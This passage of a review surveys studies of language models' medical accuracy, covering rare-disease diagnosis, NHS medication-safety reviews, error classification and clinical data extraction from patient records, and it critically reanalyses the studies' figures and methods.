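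Other results from the same study support this explanation. When the models received all the evidence at the start, every model's accuracy rose, with GPT-6 Luna's going from 47.4% to 83.9%. Ravenda and colleagues also gave the other six models the consultations that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted and asked only for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from poor questioning rather than a shortage of medical facts. The specialty scores cover only the consultations, so they do not show whether lung disease would still come last if the models had all the evidence.

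The low score could also be partly chance, since one of the 16 specialties would come last even if all were equally hard. The seven models averaged about 37% across all specialties. With 55 cases, the margin of error on 26.9% is roughly 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on how often the models failed the same cases.

#### The near-zero paediatric scores

The scores of 0.00% and 4.17% are averages across the 12 models on intermediate-level questions, the third of four difficulty levels. The 88.33% for child health comes from the easiest level, so the gap between the fields partly reflects a difference in difficulty.

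The figures also appear to come from questions with several correct options, where marking any option incorrectly makes the whole answer wrong, as with exact match on a whole record. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on this format, got only 44% of the questions right even though its F1 was 0.87.

Zhu and colleagues do not give the number of questions in each subspecialty, but the percentages suggest that some had very few. If 12 models answered two questions and gave one correct answer between them, the average would be 4.17% (1/24). Four questions and two correct answers would give the same average. Similarly, 88.33% fits five questions and 73.08% fits thirteen. A score of 0.00% could come from a single hard question. These results are too uncertain to show that models know almost nothing about cancer surgery or heart disease in children.

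#### Images

*LiveMedBench* contains no images, so images can't explain its ranking. They may matter in *Hx2Dx*, where three small models did very badly in dermatology. Of the 17 cases, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout each diagnosed one, and Ministral 8B diagnosed none. The published averages imply that the other four models reached about 52% in dermatology, slightly above their average of 48% for all cases. Skin disease was therefore hard for the weaker models but not for the stronger ones, although 17 cases are too few to be sure.

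Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested whether models use the images in 171 questions. Gemma-3-27B got 67.8% right with the correct image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. MedGemma-27B showed the same pattern. The images changed 13–20% of the answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The models answered more than half of the questions correctly in all three conditions, so the text was often enough. On questions that depended on the image, the models were in effect guessing, which may partly explain why radiology was hard for them.

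In orthopaedics, too, reliability depends heavily on the task. The three larger models got 80–85% of the Spanish orthopaedic questions right, while newer systems failed most of the difficult, image-based and mainly orthopaedic cases in ClinEdge. The specialty alone is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a model will be.

### Comparing common and rare diseases

Sorting patients by how common their disease is tests the effect of rarity more directly. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, drew 2,000 patients from a collection of published cases, each with a list of findings and a confirmed diagnosis. Models received the findings and named the five most likely diseases. The table shows how often the first disease named was correct. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

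| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

None of the eight small open models exceeded 4.6% accuracy on ultra-rare diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, lost about half of its accuracy, while the small models lost nearly all of theirs. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 points on the cases it answered both with and without reasoning. The benefit looks larger than that because, with reasoning on, the model returned no usable answer for some of the harder cases.

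The last row helps separate rarity from difficulty. The matching program compares a patient's findings with a database of disease profiles, so it does not depend on how often a disease appears in training text. It lost much less accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, which suggests these cases were not much harder in themselves. However, the people who compiled the patient records also contributed to the disease profiles. Under a stricter check for this overlap, the program's score on ultra-rare diseases could be as low as 5.2%.

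A few diseases with many patients also exaggerate the drop in accuracy on rarer diseases. Most of the small models were 8 to 25 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the rarer ones when each patient counted equally. The ratio fell to between 2 and 6 when Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight instead.

Some extremely rare diseases are well known and often written about, such as progeria, which makes children appear to age early. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, models still performed worse on the rare ones. However, the study had too few matched pairs to rule out exposure in training as the cause. The results clearly show that models do worse on rare diseases, but not how much of the gap arises because facts about them appear less often in training data.

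### Rare diseases in real hospital notes

Published cases are tidier than hospital records. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of anonymised hospital records. A language-model program searched the patients' notes for diseases listed in Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and flagged 223 patients. Four medical students reviewed the mentions and confirmed 192 diagnoses of 120 rare diseases in 145 patients. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.71.

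The program then extracted each patient's symptoms and other findings from the discharge summary, and five open models used these findings to name the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best, ranking the correct disease first for 20.3% of the diagnoses and in its top ten for 40.1%. Qwen 3 32B had the correct disease in its top ten for 37.5%, and Mixtral, the weakest, for 22.6%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so frontier models may do better.

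The top-ten scores are about 35% lower than those in an earlier study of rare-disease diagnosis. One likely reason is that these patients had an average of 128 findings, in some comparisons more than ten times as many as in earlier collections. Published case reports leave out most details unrelated to the diagnosis. A discharge summary also covers the patient's other illnesses, so the model has to identify which findings belong together.

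The drop in scores can't be attributed to real notes alone, because the studies differ in other ways. The earlier study identified rare diseases by their billing codes, but more than half of the diseases in Orphanet have no direct code, so the two studies tested different sets of diseases. The earlier study also tested systems in which several models work together, whereas Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested single models.

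Even when a model missed the disease, the patient usually had at least one finding from that disease's published profile. Eiz AlDin and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had the relevant information but ranked the diseases badly. One matching finding is weak evidence for that, because by their count a single finding can occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases. Patients whose disease the models named had many more matching findings. Some missed diagnoses may have been impossible to make from the list of findings alone, and the study did not compare the models with doctors.

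### Models tuned for medicine

Training a general model further on medical material does not always make it better at specialised facts. In the Spanish study, MedGemma-27B, which Google made by tuning Gemma-3-27B, was less accurate than the general model in 13 of 18 specialties and equal in two. It was more accurate only in haematology, neurology and anaesthesiology, by at most seven points.

Over all 1,552 questions, MedGemma scored 73.5% and Gemma 75.8%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. Some specialties had as few as ten questions, so the count of 13 mostly reflects this small overall deficit and does not show which fields the tuning harmed. On the most recent examination, held after both models were released, MedGemma was one point ahead, a difference chance could easily explain.

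Medically tuned models also did poorly on rare diseases. The best of the five that Jiang and colleagues tested, Baichuan-M2-32B, diagnosed 7.6% of the ultra-rare cases, about a third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score with reasoning on. On the hospital notes, OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model based on Llama 3, included the correct disease among its ten suggestions for 26.3% of diagnoses, against 40.1% for the general Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 is newer than the model OpenBioLLM was based on, so the tuning may not explain the whole difference.

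## Errors in applying known facts to a patient

Training text covers common drugs and illnesses at length, so a capable model seldom lacks the basic facts about them, but its advice can still be wrong for a particular patient. In 2025, two research groups found that most of the errors they audited arose when models applied known facts to a patient. Results from a specialist examination support the opposite conclusion, and the disagreement is partly due to how researchers classify errors.

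### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, asked gpt-oss-120b to read a patient's record, find unsafe prescribing and propose what to do. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 for anyone to download. It had no access to a drug database, guidelines or web search. The prompt cast it as an expert clinician, so the results don't show how it would perform without that role.

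Normand and colleagues picked 300 patients from records covering 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. Of these, 100 had a known warning sign (such as a beta-blocker prescribed to someone with asthma), 100 were similar patients without one, and 100 were other patients without one, half of whom the model had flagged. They dropped 23 patients because of poor data. One clinician with experience in medication safety then judged the model's answers for the other 277.

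The clinician found a problem in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all of them. It identified all the problems correctly in 121 patients, and in 71 of those it also proposed the right action. In most of the other 50, the action was partly right. Of the 71 patients with no problem, the model correctly flagged nothing in 59. Normand and colleagues add these 59 to the 71 fully correct answers above and report a fully correct answer for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. Among the 206 patients with a problem, the model was fully correct for 71, about a third.

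The perfect detection rate is probably inflated. The clinician saw the model's answers before judging the patients, which tends to bias reviewers towards agreement. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, its answers often changed, especially for patients it had not flagged at first. They calculated that a model this inconsistent should have agreed with the clinician in at most 87.8% of patients about whether there was a problem, but it agreed in 95.7%.

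#### Five patterns of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, a drug that specialists manage, without consulting the specialist |
| Following a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a very frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier |
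| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths that make up one dose as a duplicate prescription |
| Getting a medical fact wrong | 25 | Taking Monomil XL, a brand of angina drug, for an opioid |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

Only 14% of the failures were factual. A clinician judged that following the advice without checking it would cause no harm in 48.3% of the failures, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. In one case, which could have caused severe harm, the model recommended stopping the heart drug verapamil at once without finding out why the patient was taking it.

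One published case concerns a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. Her record showed regular use of a glucose sensor and long-term blood sugar well above the normal range, but listed no insulin. The model concluded that she was untreated and recommended starting insulin urgently to prevent diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

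The medical fact in that advice is correct, but it should have led the model to the opposite conclusion. Nobody with type 1 diabetes stays well for long without insulin, so a patient who is at home checking her glucose must be getting it from somewhere. According to the clinician, a hospital supplied it, probably through a pump, and the general practice's list of medicines didn't include hospital supplies. This is an application error because the model stated the relevant fact but drew the wrong conclusion from a gap in the record.

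#### Recounting the failures

Normand and colleagues classify the diabetes case as one of the 30 failures about how care works in practice. They exclude that group from the factual errors but attribute it to "a gap in base knowledge", because few texts set out British prescribing customs. If all 30 count as missing knowledge, the share of failures due to missing knowledge rises from 14% to 31%.

Individual cases could also be classified differently. The model recommended a lower dose of the blood thinner apixaban for a 68-year-old man because of a kidney test, although the guideline requires a further condition, such as age over 80 or low body weight. Normand and colleagues call this applying a threshold too rigidly, but the model may not have known about the second condition. They class another case as a knowledge gap, but it looks more like poor reasoning, because the model stopped a patient's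 ibuprofen and at the same time started a drug to protect the stomach from it. A third case is a reading error, in which the model warned about two similar blood pressure drugs on one list even though a note in the record explained that one was replacing the other during a shortage.

The prompt probably caused some of the overconfidence. It demanded specific actions and ruled out answers such as referring the patient to a specialist without saying what should happen next. In 42 of the 51 overconfident answers, the model acted before gathering more information, a step the prompt had discouraged. Normand and colleagues acknowledge this. If we set those 42 aside and count all 30 practice failures as missing knowledge, 81 of the remaining 136 failures, or 60%, still concern neither facts nor local customs. The study's 6-to-1 ratio therefore depends heavily on which failures are counted and how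 they are classified, but its main conclusion still holds for this model and this task.

The prompt also provides some of the better evidence for application errors, because the model made mistakes that the prompt addressed. It stated that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug on purpose, and it included a question about whether the patient was near the end of life. The model still recommended that a woman taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets stop the smaller one, though no single tablet contains her 3.75 mg dose. It also recommended calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old with dementia who was on the palliative care register.

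Normand and colleagues could not test the largest models because of computing limits, and they compared gpt-oss-120b with smaller models only by automatic scoring. The balance between the five patterns could therefore differ in a frontier model of late 2026.

### Hallucinations and difficult diagnoses

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks in medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 87.6% to over 97% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

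Physicians then audited the remaining errors and attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and a smaller share to gaps in knowledge. The total number of errors was small. For a model that is right 97% of the time, 72% of the errors is about 2% of all answers. A high share of reasoning errors can mean that other kinds of error have become rarer.

The result also depends on a broad definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues include any output that is false, illogical or unsupported by evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. Many researchers use the word only for invented facts, and under that definition few hallucinations could be failures of reasoning.

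An earlier version of the study, which tested older models such as GPT-4o, includes examples of these errors. Seven medically trained annotators checked answers about 20 published hospital cases. When asked to put events in order, a model listed simultaneous events as if they were sequential and left a patient's use of oxycodone and cocaine out of the timeline. When asked to interpret laboratory results, it failed to mention a very high lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The information was in the case each time, so some of these are closer to reading errors than to application errors.

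Normand and colleagues cite the 64–72% figure as support for their own, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they based their five patterns partly on Kim and colleagues' categories.

#### Hard cases in gastroenterology

A third study compared weaker and stronger models on the same patients. For *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms from Chinese casebooks, leaving out any they could find online. Seven models answered each case four times. Each answer had to list several possible diagnoses and name the most likely one. Twenty-two gastroenterologists, with a median of 18.5 years' experience, did the same task and could use search engines and books.

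| | Correct or helpful diagnosis on the list | Most likely diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| Gastroenterologists, average | 29.5% | 24.3% |

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still rank a wrong diagnosis first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the wrong diagnosis first in 51% of its answers, but about half of those answers included a correct or helpful one lower down the list.

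Stronger models were better both at naming a useful diagnosis and at ranking the right one first. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the right diagnosis first in about a quarter of the answers whose list was any use, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in nearly two-thirds. (These ratios are rough because the lists also got credit for diagnoses that were merely helpful.)

### An examination where wrong information persisted

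*From algorithms to operating room* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different balance of error causes in anaesthesiology. The researchers tested four models on 5,647 practice questions for China's attending physician examination, finishing in February 2025. Two of them independently assigned a cause to every wrong answer, and the whole team settled disagreements.

| Cause of wrong answers | GPT-3.5 (English) | GPT-4 (English) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
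|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 1,159 | 707 | 1,077 | 569 |
| Wrong or missing information | 875 | 583 | 1,055 | 650 |
| Ambiguous answer | 437 | 367 | 400 | 342 |
| Statistical error | 98 | 65 | 105 | 65 |
| Total | 2,569 | 1,722 | 2,637 | 1,626 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the most accurate of the four. Information errors were its largest group, at 40% of its errors, the same share as for DeepSeek-V3. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, errors of logic fell by 47% and information errors by 38%. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they fell by 39% and 33%. Information errors fell more slowly in both comparisons, which suggests that stronger models do not run out of missing-knowledge errors first.

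GPT-3.5 correctly answered 48.9% of the questions that depended on details of a particular patient and 57.2% of the others. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 71.1% and 71.2%. He and colleagues conclude that all the models struggled with clinical scenarios, but DeepSeek-R1, the best model, did about as well on the patient questions as on the others.

The 40% calls for some caution because an information error can include overlooking something stated in the question, which is a failure to use what the model was given. The models are also old as of December 2026, and newer ones may hold more of these facts. The study still shows that the pattern in the NHS records isn't universal.

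### Where errors fall in the course of care

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the cases of 1,407 patients, from first examination to long-term care. The cases came from reports published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 turned each into three to six questions with ten options apiece, and physicians checked them. Each question added new findings, and the whole conversation stayed in the model's context.

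The best of 26 models got every question right in 35.7% of cases. Cases have 4.7 questions on average, so this would correspond to about 80% accuracy per question if errors were independent. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better than attending physicians but worse than the more senior chief physicians.

Errors by the top commercial models, such as o3, peaked in the middle of the case, during diagnosis and the interpretation of results. Open medical models made most of their errors in the last quarter, during follow-up, although those questions were less complex. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models fail to retain information from earlier in the case. Some general models, such as the small GLM-4V-9B, had trouble near the start.

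A mid-case peak in errors fits the idea that strong models have trouble combining findings, but diagnosis also requires specialised facts and, in many of these cases, reading images. Accuracy on pathology images was 59.6% across models. The stage at which an error occurs is therefore not enough to tell whether the model lacked a fact, misread an image or failed to combine findings.

*LiveClin* also compared rare and common cases, which tests more directly for missing knowledge. Physicians labelled each case, and for most models accuracy on the two groups differed by less than five percentage points. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 did better on the rare cases. This seems to conflict with the steep fall in accuracy that Jiang and colleagues measured on ultra-rare diseases. The results probably differ because their models had to name the disease unaided, while *LiveClin* lists the right answer among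 the options, and recognising a rare disease takes less knowledge than recalling it.

The other result suggests that stored knowledge matters. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its training data ended and almost ten points lower on later ones. What the model had stored made a large difference, whether because it had seen the older cases in training or because the later ones required newer medicine.

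### How auditors decide what went wrong

Before classifying an error, an auditor has to establish that the model was wrong. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) traced the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 had missed back to their original question banks. Fourteen depended on a figure that MedQA had left out, and twelve were ambiguous questions that the banks had since corrected. One of the ambiguous questions described a baby with a heart murmur who could have had either of two conditions, until the bank added a muscle spasm that distinguished them. So 41% of the apparent errors were faults in the test, which an auditor might have mistaken for faults in the model's reasoning.

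For the other 37, two of the researchers read o1's written reasoning. They independently coded five answers at a time, then compared notes and revised a shared guide before continuing. This makes the labels consistent, but they could still be wrong because the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. A model might choose an option because of familiar wording and then write a plausible justification.

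This can mislead an auditor in two ways. If the justification contains a false statement about a drug, the auditor will classify the error as missing knowledge, even if that statement had no effect on the choice. If the justification gives the right rule but the conclusion is wrong, the error looks like one of application, though the model may have lacked knowledge of an exception to the rule. The apixaban case shows how hard it is to distinguish the two kinds of error from the answer alone.

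Experiments on the model would give firmer evidence of why it made an error than reading its explanations. A tester can ask for the fact several times in fresh conversations, then repeat the original case with the fact added to the prompt. If the answer becomes correct, the model had lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If the answer stays wrong, the model probably failed to apply the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* showed that a model can hold a fact and still not produce it, so failure to recall needs a separate check. The audits by He, Liu and Normand and their colleagues sorted errors by judgement, without such a test.

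#### The effect of the task

Even if every error were correctly labelled as missing knowledge or misapplication, the share of each would depend on what testers ask. Suppose a model has learned 99% of the facts needed to review common drugs and applies them correctly in 80% of long, untidy records. It lacks the needed fact in 1% of cases and misapplies a known fact in about 20%, so missing knowledge causes 5% of its errors. Now suppose it has learned 80% of the facts in a subspecialty examination and applies them correctly in 90% of the short, tidy questions. It lacks the needed fact in 20% of cases and misapplies a known fact in 8%, so missing knowledge causes 71% of its errors.

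These figures are invented, but the two situations resemble those in the NHS and anaesthesiology studies. The NHS patients mostly took familiar drugs, and the difficulty came from their age, their other illnesses and gaps in their records. The model scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. An examination question usually supplies the relevant details and no others, so answering it depends more on knowing specialised facts.

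The claim that stronger models recall the facts but misapply them is well supported for everyday medicine but doubtful for subspecialties. Anyone planning to use a model would do better to classify a sample of its errors on the intended task than to rely on another study's ratio of recall errors to application errors.

### What each kind of error calls for

Missing facts can be looked up. The model in the NHS study mistook Monomil XL for an opioid in one case and for a calcium channel blocker or a product containing clopidogrel in others. Normand and colleagues suggest automatically checking drug contents against official British sources, which should prevent this kind of mistake. Retrieving the full guideline might also have corrected the apixaban advice, whichever kind of error that was.

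Looking up facts helps much less in the case of the woman with diabetes, because the model already had the fact that she needed insulin but had no way to find out where she was getting it. Normand and colleagues recommend letting models request more information before they advise, and giving them the patient's prognosis and goals of care, which the coded records lacked. Without those details, even perfect reasoning would sometimes lead to the wrong advice. They also recommend that models explicitly consider the order of steps, to avoid unsafe sequences such as stopping a drug before a replacement is ready.

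Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning reduces these errors. Kim and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. In the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.426 at low reasoning effort, 0.459 at medium and 0.435 at high. With standard errors of 0.015 to 0.018, these differences are too small to establish which setting was best. The model found more of the real problems at high effort than at medium, but it also raised more false alarms.

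## Extracting clinical features from patient records

The answer is usually in the patient's record, so most of a model's extraction mistakes are reading errors. To fill in a field such as "history of heart attack", a person or program has to find the relevant documents, locate the mention of the condition, decide whether the writer affirms or denies it and whom it concerns, work out when it happened, settle conflicts between sources, and fit the result to the field's definition. A model may do most of this in a single reading, but separating the steps helps to trace a wrong value to its cause.

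### Finding the documents and the mention

The evidence for one registry question can be spread over dozens of documents. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, asked Claude models to list every source in three heart patients' records that might answer each of 168 registry questions. Questions about discharge had an average of 13 candidate sources, and questions about medical history and risk factors had 89. The models could answer the question from only 42% of the history sources. Records also differed greatly in size, with about 157 candidate sources per history question for one patient and 25 for another.

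A long record may not fit into a prompt. Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, worked with records that had a median length of about 3,100 pages. Their program cut the notes into paragraph-length pieces, searched these by wording and by meaning, and passed only the best matches to the model. The model can't use a relevant paragraph if the search misses it. Some information was also missing from the hospital's research database, which left out scanned documents and screenshots. The models agreed with experts less often on variables that doctors often recorded only in those files.

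Even in the right note, the relevant sentence can be hard to find. Templates and copy-and-paste fill notes with redundant text, as *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ambiguous words also cause errors. *MedError* (2025), which analysed 1,187 extraction errors from 4,237 notes, found many false reports of patients falling, mainly because "fall" has several meanings. The software also often missed patients who needed help to move, for example from a bed to a chair, because staff described the need in many different ways or only implied it. Implied facts, negation and exclusion were the three most common sources of error.

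### Negation, relatives and time

A mention of a symptom or illness can mislead without its qualifiers. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives the example "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI at 45", where MI means myocardial infarction (heart attack). Stinard argues that software can detect such qualifiers accurately, but that later stages often drop them. A search program may store "MI" as a fact about the patient, without the word "sister", and pass that to the model.

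Stinard built a search system that kept the qualifiers and used them to choose evidence suited to each question. On 362 questions about 43 hospital patients, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.8 percentage points higher with this system than with ordinary semantic search. Keeping the qualifiers without using them to choose evidence did not raise overall accuracy. Caution is warranted because a keyword program graded the answers, and Stinard created both the system and the test. Stinard's own audit found defects in 56% of the automatically generated reference answers. A later check found eight reference answers that attributed a relative's disease to the patient, a mistake the test was meant to detect.

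In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (2026), models did well on diabetes, obesity and breathlessness but worse on family history and pain, probably because doctors record these less consistently and explicitly.

Words that refer to time can make a model mistake old events for current ones, or the reverse. In *SynthEHR-eviction* (2026), a study of notes about patients who lost their homes, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task labelled an old eviction as current because the note said where the patient "resides now". It also labelled an eviction from two months earlier as old because the passage began with "history". The phrase "history of MI" could cause the same error if the heart attack happened last week.

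Exact-match scoring can understate how well a model extracts the timing of clinical events. In *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* (2026), Qwen2.5 linked events to times in French clinical notes. Its precision for rare-disease diagnoses was 0.53 by exact match but 0.85 when people checked the answers. Many of the answers that exact match counted as errors were correct but were worded differently from the reference or missing from it.

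### Conflicting sources and the field's definition

Patient records sometimes contain contradictions that a model can't resolve just by reading each sentence correctly. Chen (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, describes lung clinic notes that reported more coughing in the history section but called the patient "clinically stable" in the assessment. Many of these contradictions arose because doctors had copied text from earlier notes. Chen prompted the model to follow the assessment when recording whether the patient had the disease. Without such a rule, a model has to guess which section the researchers would trust.

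The value must then fit the field's definition. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested how much this depends on the prompt's wording by using three prompts to request the same fields from hospital discharge summaries. One used continuous prose, another asked for supporting quotations first, and the third was a questionnaire. For 17 of the fields, the model had to choose "yes", "no" or "not documented".

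With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, 68.6% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", and 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the median kappa between prompts rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for GPT-5.4 nano and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the full GPT-5.4. The answers therefore mostly agreed across prompts on whether a note reported a finding, but differed more on whether the note recorded it as absent or didn't mention it.

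Murin also asked the models to choose the main reason for admission from 47 options. Changing the prompt changed the answer for about 12% of notes with GPT-5.4 and about 30% with GPT-5.4 nano. Switching from one model to the other changed it for 46–48%, partly because the larger model used catch-all categories such as "other" much less. Murin had no human reference answers, so the figures measure consistency, not accuracy. They still suggest that a research team that changes models partway through a dataset should re-extract the earlier records.

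### The cardiac registry study

Hospitals in the United States send data on heart procedures to registries run by the American College of Cardiology. Trained staff called abstractors read each patient's record and answer a long list of set questions. In a study released in August 2026, Matheson and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work at two hospitals. In a pilot at the first hospital, they searched for candidate sources. The main test, at the second hospital, used 232 questions from CathPCI, a registry of heart catheterisations and procedures to open narrowed arteries. The test covered 25 patients and produced 4,214 observations, each pairing one patient with one question.

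Two certified abstractors answered the questions independently. They agreed on about 98% and settled the rest by discussion to produce the reference answers. Before seeing the models' output, they sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, answered the simpler ones. Each prompt contained the registry's full definition of the field. Each prompt also assigned the model the role of clinical abstractor, so the study does not show how the models would perform without a role. For most questions, the models received only the types of document that the abstractors had selected.

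Overall accuracy was 89.6%, including the 2% of answers that matched only partly. The models declined to answer 1% of the time. Easy questions applied to more patients, which raised the overall figure. When Matheson and colleagues gave all 232 questions equal weight, accuracy was 84.0%. The table covers the 157 questions that had at least 20 answers.

| Category | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range across questions |
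|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | 62 | 96.1% | 78.3–100% |
| Presence of a condition (yes or no) | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory and physical measurements | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Event timing | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

#### Individual fields

Accuracy varied widely even within a category. Among the yes/no questions about a condition, the models answered those on diabetes and high blood pressure correctly for all 25 patients, but the one on history of heart attack for only 17 (68%). Matheson and colleagues explain that a record may contain a heart attack that the patient reported but no doctor confirmed. It may also mention Q waves, a feature of the heart tracing that can indicate old damage, without establishing their age. The abstractor then has to decide what counts as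 a heart attack under the registry's rules.

The models scored lowest on the reason for the catheterisation visit, which they got right for three patients, or 12%. They had to combine the patient's symptoms, heart tracing, blood tests and doctors' notes, then choose one of the registry's codes. Arrival time scored 20%. The triage note, the ambulance crew's handover and the nurse's intake form can each give a different time, and the model has to select the one the registry requires. The models also made errors on some fields that look simple. Body weight scored 72%, perhaps because a record often contains several weights.

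#### Reasons for the fall in accuracy

Matheson and colleagues attribute the fall from 96% to 62% to increasing ambiguity, but the categories also differ in other ways. A yes/no question is easier to guess correctly than one with a long list of codes. Many of the event flags are for complications, which most patients don't have, so a program that always answered "no" might also score well. The published precision and recall figures do not rule this out, because they compare correct answers with wrong and declined ones and do not measure how many of the patients with a condition the models found.

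The timing questions also involved more reading, because the models received the whole record instead of a selection of documents for arrival, discharge and the start of the procedure. The low scores on arrival (20%) and discharge (60%) may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of finding the evidence. These two scores also heavily affect the category's mean, which covers only four questions. The start and end of the procedure scored 88% and 80%. The choice of models, however, probably narrowed the gap, because the weaker model handled the simpler questions.

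Another possibility is that the hardest questions have no single correct answer. Matheson and colleagues doubt this because the abstractors agreed on 98% of the 4,214 observations, but that figure does not rule it out. The abstractors disagreed on about 84 observations, and the models' two worst questions produced only 42 wrong answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on all 42 and still reached 98%. Matheson and colleagues did not record human agreement for each question or category, and they name this as the next thing to measure.

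With only 25 patients, the scores for individual fields are imprecise. A score of 17 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 48% and 83%, and a score of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 87%. The difference in accuracy between diabetes and heart attack history is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted the study, and the other two advise it. Carta's abstractors also produced the reference answers. Because the company employs abstractors, it may benefit from evidence that models cannot yet replace them. However, the study reports the score for each of the 157 questions, so readers can check how much the averages depend on a few questions.

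### Ultrasound reports and lung clinic notes

Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, tested extraction from much shorter texts, using 49 ultrasound reports from a clinic in Canada. They asked for 185 fields about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. To keep the reports private, they ran small open models on their own computer. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0% of the fields right. Llama 3 8B scored 80.5% and Mistral 7B 78.9%, while a research assistant working by hand scored 98.4%.

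The best model did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%). It did worse on free text (80.0%) and on fields with a fixed list of options (77.3%), where it often had to interpret a negation or match a doctor's term to the list. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall score, because fixed-list fields made up 157 of the total, which would put the weighted average at about 78%. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

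The research assistant rarely misunderstood a report. A typical mistake was to read the three dimensions of a growth correctly but enter them together instead of in separate fields. Li and colleagues therefore describe the errors of models and humans as complementary. They suggest that automatic rules check dates and numbers, and that people check the fields that need interpretation.

The contrast between the two is less clear than this suggests, because the model also failed to split some measurements. The study does not report the assistant's accuracy by field type, so it does not show that the model beat a person on any of them. The evidence for having people check the interpretive fields is stronger, since the model made more errors there and a wrong option from the list looks as valid as the right one.

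Accuracy also varied between reports and occasionally fell below 65%. Li and colleagues traced the worst results to unusual formatting and to reports with many negated or conditional findings. Someone who checks only a few typical reports could easily miss these failures.

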